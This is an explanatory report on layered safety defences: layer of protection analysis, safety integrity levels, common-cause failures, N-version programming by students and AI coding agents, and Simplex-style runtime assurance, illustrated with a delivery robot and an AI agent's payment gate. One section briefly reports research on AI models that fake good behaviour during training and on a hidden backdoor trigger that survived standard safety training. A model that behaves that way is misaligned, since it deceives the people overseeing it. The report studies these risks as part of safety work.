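# Safety components in layered defences: final safeguard or one layer among several, and who is liable when they fail

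## What is a safety component, and what does its place among the layers mean?

A safety component is a part of a machine or a software system whose job is to prevent or reduce harm when something else goes wrong. The something else can be another part, a person or the surroundings. Emergency stop buttons are safety components, and so are collision-avoidance units in aircraft and filters that block dangerous commands from an AI agent. A motor is not one, although people can certainly get hurt when it fails, because its job is to move the machine. Engineers often start from the function instead of the part: in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, a safety function is any function whose failure can immediately increase risk. (European law has a definition of its own, which comes later with the rest of the law.)

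Safety components seldom work alone. A layer is any one measure, technical or human, that can stop a dangerous course of events. Defence in depth is protection by several layers, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. The term is most closely associated with nuclear power. *Defense in depth*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says that designers build several independent layers so that they never depend exclusively on one, "no matter how robust". *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reviews the Commission's own history and notes that even there people had not always used or defined the term consistently.

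The standard picture comes from the psychologist James Reason's *Human error* (2000), which compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and shifting. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the danger through.

How often layers fail together depends on whether their weaknesses are independent. A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that defeats two or more layers at once. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, notes that this can happen because parts that look redundant may share software, communication links, calibration or a power supply. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines a "safety layer" as totally independent of every other layer, so much of what others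 call a layer would not qualify. This report uses the looser sense and treats independence as something to check separately.

A demand is an occasion when a layer is needed because the layers before it have failed. AIChE also defines it as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail". The share of demands on which a layer fails is its probability of failure on demand; the arithmetic is in the next section.

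### A near-collision on the pavement

Pavement delivery robots are a convenient example because they are simple and there are now many of them. Serve Robotics, an American maker, deployed its 2,000th in December 2025 and operates in 20 cities. A hypothetical one might have four layers.

- A learned route planner, meaning a model trained on data, picks the path and the speed. It is not a safety component, but it steers around people and so prevents most trouble before it starts.
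- A separate obstacle-stop unit, which the robot's builder bought from a supplier, watches a zone in front of the robot with its own laser scanner. If anything enters the zone, the unit cuts the drive and brakes.
- A remote human supervisor watches over several robots by video and can halt or steer any of them.
- A soft bumper gives way on contact and switches off the motors.

The builder is the integrator, the firm that puts a supplier's component into a finished product. Real robots resemble this one. In *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice*, Serve's head of safety, Streeter (2026), describes learned models for perception, a rule-based guardrail that keeps the robot within set limits, and trained supervisors as an additional layer.

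Starship, another maker, gives its robots' speed as 6.4 km/h, or about 1.8 metres per second, and Streeter gives a braking rate of about half the acceleration of gravity. With these figures, the braking distance, $v^2/2a$, is 32 centimetres. This is slightly longer than the stopping distance in an older description on the robotics site Robohub, which is under a foot (30 centimetres). Suppose that a child steps out of a doorway 1.5 metres ahead and freezes, and that the stop unit's zone reaches one metre forward and the unit responds in a tenth of a second. The last two figures are invented, but not unreasonable.

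| Time | Distance to the child | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.50 m | The planner mistakes the child for part of a parked scooter and holds its speed |
| 0.28 s | 1.00 m | The child is inside the stop unit's zone: a demand on the unit |
| 0.38 s | 0.82 m | The unit cuts the drive and brakes |
| 0.74 s | 0.50 m | The robot stands still and alerts the supervisor |
| After that | 0.50 m | The supervisor reacts, checks the picture and decides when the robot may go on |

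The bumper touches nothing. If the stop unit had failed, the bumper would have hit the child at 0.84 seconds. By then nothing could have prevented the collision, and the bumper's role would have been to soften it.

The supervisor hardly counts as a layer against a child who steps out at close range. By Streeter's figures, people typically take less than a second to respond to a signal when focused and up to two seconds when distracted, and a video link adds some delay. At 1.8 metres per second, the robot covers 3.6 metres in two seconds. To stop it short of the child, the supervisor would have to apply the brakes within about two thirds of a second of the child's first step, and nobody watching several robots can be relied on to do that. The same supervisor may be the best layer against a slower problem, such as a robot parked across a wheelchair ramp. Whether a safeguard counts as a layer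 therefore depends on the danger, which a bare list of a robot's safeguards doesn't show.

In the example, the stop unit brought the robot into a safe state, a condition that ends the danger. For a street-sweeping robot in a public place, the testing company Intertek (2026) says this usually just means stopping and staying stopped until it is safe to resume. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can itself be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone. A four-wheeled delivery robot has none of those problems on the pavement, but if the stop unit halts it in the middle of a road, that replaces the danger to a pedestrian with a danger from cars.

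### Three meanings of "final"

People who call a component the final safeguard, or the last line of defence, can mean at least three things, and the delivery robot example shows how they differ.

They may mean last in time. On the robot, that is the bumper, because everything else, including the stop unit, has a chance to act before it.

They may mean final in authority, meaning that no other part of the system can overrule the component. The stop unit is final in this way. Even if the planner calls for full speed or the supervisor pushes the joystick forward, the wheels stay still while the child is in the zone. The emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant is similar. It overrides the basic control system once conditions leave preset limits.

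Or they may mean that the component is the only protection left. In this sense, whether the stop unit is the final safeguard depends on the pedestrian. If it fails, the child in the doorway still has the bumper, but an elderly man leaning on a stick may have nothing, because a bumper that gently pushes the stick away can still make him fall. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) includes a dummy hiking pole among the test objects for a litter-collecting robot in a park, because a robot that ignores a pole may make the person using it fall.

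Authority and being the only protection are the easiest pair to confuse, but the ISO standard on emergency stops separates them in two neighbouring clauses. An emergency stop must override all other functions in every operating mode, but it is only a "complementary protective measure", which designers may not use as a substitute for guards and other safety functions. From here on, "final safeguard" means the only protection left between the danger and the harm.

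Software has the same structure. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans and then acts through tools such as email, databases or payment systems. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out checks for each stage of an agent's work: filters on inputs, verification of the plan against fixed constraints, permission gates and sandboxes (closed-off environments) around the tools, and human approval for some steps. Logs run throughout, but they don't stop anything by themselves. A permission gate that can refuse any command has final authority over the model, but whether it is the final safeguard depends on the command. If the agent deletes a file, a backup may still restore it, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

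### Actual, counted and stated roles

A component's place among the layers also depends on who is describing it, and its actual, counted and stated roles may differ. Its actual role is what it does in the running system. Its counted role is what the safety case (the documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) relies on it to do. Its stated role is what its maker tells buyers, users and the public it does.

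The park robot had a camera and a bumper, and the camera did more in practice than it was credited with in the safety argument. Memmesheimer and colleagues tested the camera with the hiking pole, the thin chrome leg of a charcoal grill, and dummies of a five-year-old, standing and squatting. The robot detected the objects in most instances, though it missed the grill leg at least once. So the camera did prevent collisions, but it did not count in the safety argument because it had no safety rating and only the bumper belonged to a safety function.

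The requirements for counting a safeguard as a layer are meant to be strict. For chemical plants, AIChE lists seven attributes that a safeguard needs before engineers may treat it as an independent protection layer. One is reliability. Others require someone to validate, maintain and audit the safeguard, restrict access to it and manage changes. A camera that usually works but runs on software that may change next month does not yet meet these requirements.

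Giving a component too little credit in this way mostly costs money, but giving it too much is dangerous. The same robot shows how that could happen. Its autonomous mode had a target speed of 0.3 metres per second. Under remote control it went faster, and the impact force exceeded the acceptable limit. Anyone who had credited the bumper based on the slow mode would have relied on protection that was inadequate under remote control. In *Closing the gaps*, a study of automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) treat this as a general weakness of safety arguments. They say that the evidence may be thin or the reasoning incomplete, and that an argument that was sound at launch can become unsound as the system and its surroundings change.

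A component's actual role can differ from its stated role as soon as it leaves the factory. The German company SICK sells two closely related laser scanners. The manual for one, SICK's *TiM781* (2024), lists "anti-collision of mobile platforms" among its typical uses, and a few lines later states that the device is not a safety component under the machine safety standards. An integrator who mounts it as a robot's only obstacle sensor gives it an actual role that SICK disclaimed, even though the robot will brake for pedestrians on most days. The other scanner, described in SICK's *TiM7xxS* (2024), has a safety rating, but its stated role is narrow. It performs only part of a safety function, passing sensor information to a separate logic unit, and the function is complete only in the finished machine. The manual also rules out outdoor use, which would exclude the imagined delivery robot.

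The role a company states for a safety layer and the role counted in the safety case diverge most easily when that layer is a human supervisor. Starship tells the public that its robots are "constantly monitored by a remote assistant". The trade magazine Electro Optics has described the same company's assistants as on standby in case the robots call on them. In a 2025 video from ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a speaker showing a fleet of delivery robots says that operators are always monitoring, but also that the robots run more than 99 per cent autonomously and that one that meets a fallen tree stops by itself and then alerts a person. These may all be fair descriptions of one arrangement, but a safety case has to be more specific, because a person who watches continuously and a person who answers alerts protect against different things. On the timings above, a sound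 safety case for the imagined robot would give the supervisor no credit in the doorway incident, even if the builder's website prominently advertised constant human monitoring.

### Who needs to know

The supplier of the stop unit has to decide how reliable to make it, what to test and what to print in the manual, often without knowing which machines will use it. If those machines have other layers of protection, a cheaper unit that occasionally fails may be good enough. The integrator, believing that the stop unit will always act, may leave out a second sensor or let the robot drive faster. Each firm's decision can be reasonable on its own assumptions and still leave the robot with less protection than either firm thinks it has.

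Users also act on the description. A supervisor who thinks the stop unit is a final safeguard may watch less closely than one who thinks it is a backup. Trusting a safeguard more than its performance warrants is called over-reliance, and it can remove a layer of human supervision that is still counted in the safety case.

The child in the doorway hasn't read a manual or chosen any of this. If the robot hits someone, the injured person has to work out which layer should have acted and which firm was responsible for it, mostly from documents that the supplier and the integrator wrote.

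## How much protection does each layer add?

The chemical industry's standard method for working this out is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). An analyst estimates how often one dangerous course of events would begin, then multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failing to stop it. The result is an estimate of how often harm will occur, which the company compares with the highest frequency it is willing to tolerate.

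Individual companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), a branch of AIChE, collected their practice in its 2001 handbook, *Layer of Protection Analysis*. Before LOPA, according to the handbook, the loudest or most persistent person in the room sometimes decided how many layers a plant needed. CCPS calls LOPA "semiquantitative", which is fair, since many of the inputs are round powers of ten.

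If $D$ is the number of demands a year and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two layers' probabilities of failure on demand, the expected frequency of harm is

$$f = D \times P_1 \times P_2$$

The delivery robot can serve as an example again, but with a slower danger than the child in the doorway, because the remote supervisor had no time to help there. Suppose that a man is kneeling on the pavement 15 metres ahead to tie his shoe. He is in plain view for about eight seconds before the robot reaches him. The planner mistakes someone like him for a bag twice a year. The obstacle-stop unit fails on 1 such demand in 100 and the supervisor on 1 in 10, so the expected number of collisions is $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.002$ a year, or one in 500 years. That sounds negligible for one robot, but a fleet of 2,000 would have about four a year. (The bumper doesn't appear in the sum because the event being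 counted is the collision itself.)

The supervisor's 1 in 10 is the figure Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives as typical for an operator who has to act in a well-designed control system. HSE accepts 1 in 100 at best, and only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Somebody watching several robots by video could easily do worse than 1 in 10.

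### Which safeguards the sum may include

The multiplication only works for layers that are reliable and open to testing and audit, as AIChE's list of attributes requires. Each layer must also be specific to the hazard, meaning that it can stop this particular course of events, and independent of the other layers and of whatever started those events.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the guidance written after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, shows that these conditions exclude many plausible safeguards. Fire-fighting equipment gets no credit against an explosion because it can neither prevent the blast nor shield people from it, though it may get some against pollution. A gas detector that detects an overflowing tank is only part of a layer. Something must also stop the flow before the vapour ignites, and it may not use a valve that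 another layer relies on. Operators who check the tanks only in passing get no credit. Scheduled rounds can get some if there is a written procedure and someone verifies that the rounds take place.

By these rules the robot's supervisor is a doubtful layer, because the supervisor's halt command and the stop unit use the same brakes. In slides on LOPA's limits, HSE (2016) raises the same problem with plant operators, who may depend on the ordinary control system's sensor or operate equipment that belongs to another layer. The problem would be worse if the supervisor looked at the screen only when the stop unit raised an alert, because the supervisor would then never see the cases the unit had missed, and the 1 in 10 figure would have no basis.

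### Safety integrity levels

A builder who knows how much risk a layer must remove can write that into its specification. The usual scale is the four safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (demands at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous demands) |
|---|---|---|
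| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, which for the robot means the scanner, the logic and the brakes together. Suppliers quote SILs for single parts, but HSE says the builder must confirm that the complete function reaches the required level. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers design the hardware and write the software, because nobody can determine a finished program's failure probability by inspecting it.

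With a failure on 1 demand in 100, the stop unit would sit on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, though strictly, two demands a year already put it in the right-hand column. There are two columns because some faults stay hidden. A relay can burn out without anyone knowing until the next test or demand. If demands are rare, tests reveal most of these faults first, and the chance that the unit is dead when needed is roughly $\lambda T/2$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of such faults and $T$ is the time between tests. If demands are frequent, a demand will usually reveal the fault before a test does. Harm then happens about as often as the faults do, so the standard uses a rate per hour instead.

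The robot example still uses a probability per demand because it assumes a different kind of failure, one that can occur on one demand and not the next. For example, a scanner may miss a pedestrian whose black trousers reflect too weakly, then detect the next pedestrian.

### A cause that defeats both layers

Now suppose that on 1 demand in 200 the shared brakes don't hold, because they are worn or the pavement is icy. This defeats the stop unit and the supervisor together. On the other 199 demands the two fail independently, as before. The chance that both fail is

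$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.006$$

With two demands a year, that makes 0.012 collisions, six times the earlier figure. (If the original 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 already included the brake failures, the answer is about 0.011, so it makes little difference how one keeps the books.)

The brakes fail half as often as the stop unit does by itself and a twentieth as often as the supervisor, yet they now cause about five sixths of the collisions, so improving the other parts hardly helps. If the supplier makes the stop unit ten times more reliable, collisions fall only from 0.012 to about 0.010 a year. Adding a third layer that fails on 1 demand in 10 but uses the same brakes has the same effect. The supervisor reduces collisions from about 0.030 to 0.012 a year, a factor of two and a half, whereas the builder had expected a factor of ten.

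All of this depends on the 1 in 200 figure, which is the number the builder is least likely to know. The supplier can test the stop unit and the operating company can test its supervisors, but neither test would necessarily include an icy slope. Most of the real accidents with shared causes discussed later involved something as ordinary as an icy slope.

### When the demands rise

The demand rate, the first factor in the formula, depends on how well everything in front of the safety component works, not on the component itself. If that performance changes after the safety case is finished, the demand rate changes too.

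Suppose the planner's developers test new versions on robots with the stop unit switched on. When the planner misjudges a pedestrian, the robot brakes and nobody gets hurt. The developers record no collisions and are under pressure to make deliveries faster, so they let the planner pass closer to people and slow down later. Demands on the protective layers rise from 2 to 20 a year. The stop unit is unchanged, and its data sheet is still accurate.

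| Situation | Demands a year | Both layers fail on | Collisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers fail independently | 2 | 1 demand in 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Shared brake failure | 2 | about 1 in 170 | 0.012 |
| Developers lean on the stop unit, independent layers | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Developers lean on the stop unit, shared brake failure | 20 | about 1 in 170 | 0.12 |

The risk rises tenfold, with or without the shared cause. The developers would need a stop unit that fails on 1 demand in 1,000, one integrity level better, to restore the original risk. With the shared brakes even that wouldn't be enough, because at 20 demands a year the brakes alone cause 0.1 collisions a year.

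The tenfold figure depends on each failure being a new one. The effect is smaller for a burnt-out relay, because the first demand after the fault reveals it, and further demands add little once someone has repaired the unit. Simple multiplication is about right for perception errors, which are likely to matter most in a robot that has to recognise people.

According to HSE's guidance, even a control system with no safety function can raise the demand rate when it fails, so designers should take its failures into account and keep it separate from the protective system. This is harder with a planner that changes every few weeks, because the demand rate in the safety case may come from an earlier version. The builder can deal with this by counting how often the stop unit acts and treating a rise as a warning, even if every stop succeeded.

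### Programs written separately

Brakes are at least a visible shared part, but two software layers can fail together without sharing any part. The best evidence comes from N-version programming, which relies on versions not failing together. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and a voter takes the majority answer. If each version fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a given pair fails together on only 1 input in a million.

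*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version passed 200 random tests, the experimenters ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

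Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255, and eight programs failed together on two of those.

Using two universities didn't help, because all the common faults the experimenters analysed turned up at both. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others had to check whether three points lie on a straight line and forgot one of the ways they can. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame. People make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

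Knight and Leveson's experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming argued that a more disciplined development process would restore independence. Knight and Leveson concluded that a system with several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, but can still be useful.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, which gave 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million random inputs. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115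 expected if their failures had been independent.

That is a smaller excess than in 1986, but it doesn't show that the agents were more diverse than the students, because one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for most of the predicted overlap. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, the prediction was about 3 shared failures and the actual count was 419.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Under the specification, programs must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Switching to a different agent often didn't change which inputs caused failures. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents where both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

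Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting is worthwhile. They tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. This drop somewhat overstates the benefit, because one bad program contributes more than half of the 387, and any two sound programs will outvote it. Voting got rid of unusual mistakes but hardly affected the common one. Groups at the 95th percentile failed on 419 inputs, as did the worst groups, compared with 429 for single programs at the 95th percentile.

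One task can't settle the matter, but a broader test gave similar results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models 224 programming problems, leaving out those too easy or too hard to be informative. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, that figure dropped to 24 per cent. Prompting a model differently made almost no difference. Most of the models were older or smaller, so the exact percentages will soon be out of date.

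Nogueira and colleagues also found that the overlap was greater on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. A safety layer is mostly needed in unusual situations, so its average independence in ordinary ones probably overstates how independent it will be when it is needed.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for what is going on. Let $b$ be the chance that an AI system makes a certain error in a given situation, and $t$ the chance that a second system, checking the first, misses it. Even if nothing else connects the two, the average chance that an error gets past both is

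$$P = E[b]\,E[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

The first term is the multiplication that LOPA relies on. The covariance is positive when the same situations are hard for both systems. Suppose two detectors share no parts and each misses 1 pedestrian in 100 overall, but only on rainy nights, which make up a tenth of the demands. On those nights each misses 1 in 10, independently of the other, so both miss 1 in 100. Over the whole year both miss 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the 1 in 10,000 that simple multiplication would have given.

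### Do AI safety techniques share their failures?

AI developers now also describe their safety work as defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the layers differ enough for this to work. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that they all fail together is 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but still 0.1 if they always fail under the same conditions.

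One analysis takes seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and assesses, by argument, which of seven general conditions could defeat each one. The three techniques that fit most easily into current training are training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. These three share nearly all of their weaknesses. For instance, all three could fail if a model learns early on to fake good behaviour during training, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model behaves well in training but generalises badly to new situations.

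Some experiments suggest that layers can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who gave language models a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and found that several standard training methods, applied together, could fail to remove it. Ghanem reports a study by Goel and colleagues in which the errors of different language models became more alike as the models became more capable.

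Still, the seven-by-seven table shows which techniques share failure conditions, not how likely they are to fail together. Each entry means that a technique has some real chance of failing under a condition, but that chance might be 2 per cent for one technique and 90 per cent for another. Two techniques could both be vulnerable to deceptive models and yet catch different ones. Estimating joint failure requires the covariance between failures, and the table contains no probabilities. One of the seven conditions, that a technique costs too much for companies to adopt, would also explain why a layer is missing rather than how an existing layer fails.

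Dung and Mai also deliberately leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and other controls that work even if training has failed. These are the closest equivalents of the robot's stop unit, and including them might well have made the set of defences look more diverse. Even so, the table includes an encouraging pair, debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Their weaknesses hardly overlap, except that both could fail through bad generalisation, but nobody yet knows whether the two work well together.

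Correlated layers can still be worth having, as the voting results show. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and its judgements uncertain, but they make a good case that developers shouldn't assume safeguards fail independently when estimating their combined protection. Measuring how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated would require experiments that record which cases get past several techniques at once.

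### Making the layers different

The usual remedy for shared causes of failure is to make the layers differ in ways that matter for the hazard. For protective systems that guard against the same danger, HSE recommends using different technologies, manufacturers or software, and physically separating their sensors, wiring and power. Maintenance should also differ between layers, because a technician who misunderstands the calibration procedure will probably miscalibrate both sensors.

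Sensors that work on different physical principles tend to have different blind spots. A laser scanner measures reflected light and can miss a clean glass door, which an ultrasonic sensor detects because glass reflects sound. But thick, soft clothing absorbs sound and black clothing absorbs light, so a person in a heavy black coat may be hard for both to detect. A contact bumper depends on neither light nor sound. The designer therefore has to check how well each sensor detects each hazard, since using two different technologies doesn't guarantee that either will detect a particular pedestrian.

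Using different suppliers protects against faults that one factory or team introduces. It protects less if both suppliers buy the same chip or build on the same AI model. Ghanem argues that two companies can be separate in every way the usual verification standards require and still share blind spots, because they license the same model or train on the same public data. A simple fixed rule, such as refusing any payment above a limit, doesn't inherit blind spots from training data, but it only covers the faults its author thought of.

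Separating protection from ordinary control also reduces the risk that layers will fail together. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a dedicated safety system for ATLAS, one of the detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, that can put equipment into a safe state independently of the software that runs it day to day. The robot's stop unit is separate in the same way, except that it relies on the shared brakes.

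Protection also depends on what the system does when its layers disagree. Knight and Leveson mention an early Swedish railway system with two separately written programs, which turned the signals to red whenever the results differed. This catches every error except one that both programs make identically, and it needs no vote to decide which result is right. A robot can do something similar by stopping if either of two sensors reports a person, although this causes more false stops.

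### Why rare failures are hard to measure

All of these calculations need failure probabilities, and showing that one is small takes a lot of evidence. If a layer has handled $n$ demands without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure probability is at most about $3/n$. Supporting the stop unit's figure of 1 in 100 therefore requires about 300 demands in a row without a failure, which would take one robot 150 years at two demands a year.

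A fleet of 2,000 robots would collect 300 demands in a month. At that rate, it would take about nine months to support a figure of 1 in 1,000 for both layers together, and seven or eight years to rule out a shared cause that defeats both layers on 1 demand in 10,000. These estimates assume that the software, streets and weather stay representative throughout, which a company that updates its planner every month can't promise. They also assume that the company notices every demand. If both layers miss the kneeling man and he happens to move out of the way, the trip may look uneventful in the log.

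Some failures are missing from the estimate because nobody foresaw how large they could be. In 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. As Sakharov recounts, the helium flow was well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis, and CERN had to revise both the analysis and the protection.

The failure rates required at the strictest safety levels are too low to measure directly. To support a claim of one dangerous failure in a billion hours, the limit of SIL 4, the fleet would have to run day and night for about 170 years without a failure. For software, measuring two less reliable layers separately and multiplying the results doesn't solve the problem. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, explains that the multiplication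 requires the two programs to fail independently, and that no feasible experiment can show they do at such low failure rates.

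## When can one component be treated as the final safeguard?

If failures are too rare to measure, engineers can try to prove that they won't happen. They have little hope of proving this for a learned route planner, but a component that only has to work out whether the robot can still stop may be simple enough. This is the best technical argument for deliberately making one small component the final safeguard and concentrating on verifying it.

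The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the machine while a simpler, verified one stands by, and a monitor switches control to the simpler one before the machine crosses a safety boundary. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws based on those of the older 747. Engineers also call the approach runtime assurance, or doer and checker.

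### How the switch works

A robot driving at full speed towards a wall 20 centimetres away hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor therefore has to test whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe if the complex one kept control until the next check, not just whether the machine is safe now. If it could, the complex controller carries on; otherwise the simple one takes over at once.

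For a robot heading towards something stationary, the complex controller may continue as long as

$$d \ge v(t_c + t_r) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the speed, $t_c$ the time between checks, $t_r$ the response time and $a$ the braking rate. With the delivery robot's earlier figures (1.78 metres per second, a tenth of a second to respond, braking at half the acceleration of gravity) and a check every twentieth of a second, the right-hand side comes to 0.59 metres. The stop unit acts at one metre, so it has about 40 centimetres to spare. The monitor should require some extra distance before it hands control back, because otherwise the robot would stutter at the boundary.

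The planner affects this test only through the speed, so its developers can replace it every few weeks without anyone redoing the proof. The design also seems to solve the problem of rising demands, because a layer that never fails would still allow no collisions with ten times as many demands.

But a proof holds only under certain conditions. If at least one condition fails on a share $q$ of demands, and each of those demands ends in a collision, the expected number of collisions is $D \times q$, so the demand rate matters again. In the earlier example, icy pavements and worn brakes alone made $q$ at least 1 in 200, and a proof that assumes dry ground doesn't reduce how often pavements are icy.

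### Four conditions, on a pavement

A final safeguard has to cover the whole hazard, detect it reliably, have the time and authority to act, and have a safe state to put the system in. The delivery robot's stop unit has difficulty meeting each of these requirements.

The unit's worst weakness is that it covers only the zone in front of the robot. If the robot reverses into a toddler or drives off a kerb, nothing enters that zone and the unit is not triggered. If its laser sweeps a flat plane 20 centimetres above the ground, the beam also passes over the hand of someone who has fallen. The unit can be the final safeguard against driving forwards into something upright, but the builder needs a different safeguard for each of the other dangers.

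Sensing can at least be partly proved reliable. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on the group's earlier design for self-driving cars, Perception Simplex, whose safety layer uses a conventional laser-based detector instead of a learned one. The group showed that this detector is certain to find an obstacle at distance $x$ when the obstacle's height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and its settings. A low object therefore has to be close before detection is certain, which sets a maximum safe speed.

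This guarantee covers the geometry and assumes that the laser works and measures correctly. It doesn't cover black trousers that reflect too little light, or mud on the sensor's window, so another component has to detect such problems. The safety-case templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, give a safety monitor recovery actions and three guards, for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On the robot, an environmental guard might detect heavy rain and a health guard might detect a dirty window. The stop unit as described so far is only a behaviour guard.

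Time runs short in ordinary situations. On ice that allows braking at only a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, the robot needs almost 1.8 metres to stop. Its zone is one metre deep, so it would hit the child in the doorway at about 1.2 metres per second. To keep the guarantee on such ice, the robot would have to drive no faster than 1.3 metres per second, and it would need a signal that the pavement was icy.

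Even on dry ground, if a child runs towards the robot at two metres per second, the two collide less than 0.3 seconds after the child enters the zone, with the robot still moving at almost 0.9 metres per second. The unit met its specification, but its one-metre zone was calculated for a stationary obstacle.

The unit can overrule both the planner and the supervisor, which makes authority look easier to establish, but it can only command the brakes. No change to the unit's own design can ensure that they grip.

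The last condition is that the machine has a safe state to fall back to. Bansal and colleagues formally require a set of safe states in which the fallback action always leads to another state in the set, so that the machine can stay safe indefinitely. Standing still is nearly always safe for a robot on a pavement, but not for one in the road. The remedy is to move the boundary back to the kerb and let the robot start crossing only if it can finish. But to enforce that, the unit would have to recognise roads, traffic lights and approaching cars, which requires the kind of learned perception that Simplex was meant to keep out of the safety layer.

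The other repairs, which are all-round sensing, an estimate of the road's grip and a prediction of where children will run, would also each make the stop unit more useful but harder to verify. A builder who wants a proof has to accept a narrow claim, perhaps that the unit is the final safeguard against driving forwards into an upright, stationary object on dry ground below a stated speed. The safety case then has to cover all other situations by other means.

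Some software comes closer to meeting the conditions. Suppose that an AI agent can pay money only through one gate, which refuses any payment that would take the day's total above £500. The gate has all the time it needs and complete authority, it reads the exact amount instead of estimating it from a sensor, and not paying is usually a safe state. Coverage is still the weak point, because the gate can't stop a loss if the agent can also change a supplier's bank details and leave a human to make the payment next week. Unlike most filters that rely on a model's judgement, though, the gate can be a final safeguard against the agent itself spending more than £500 in a day.

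### Letting the safeguard use the system it checks

A safeguard that meets its conditions by being very cautious may stop the machine so often that nobody wants to use it. Perception Simplex brakes for any obstacle in its field of view that comes close enough, including a car parked in the next lane, because its safety layer has no information about where the lanes are. The learned driving system has this information, but safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from using it because it is unverified. Synergistic Simplex is an attempt to relax that rule without losing the guarantee, using two communication links.

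If the learned system proposes an action that fails the safety check, the safety layer sends back the constraint that the action broke and asks for another proposal. It brakes only if the second proposal fails too. Bansal and colleagues prove that the action carried out is always safe, provided that the check never approves an unsafe action, a safe fallback always exists and the system stays within its stated limits. The proof is short because the procedure can only return a proposal that passed the check or the fallback, which is assumed to be safe. Nearly all the difficulty is in meeting the assumptions.

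The other link, from the learned system to the safety layer, is more controversial. The source of a piece of information determines whether the safety layer may use it.

- It may not use anything that also feeds the learned obstacle detector, because one fault could then mislead both the detector and its checker.
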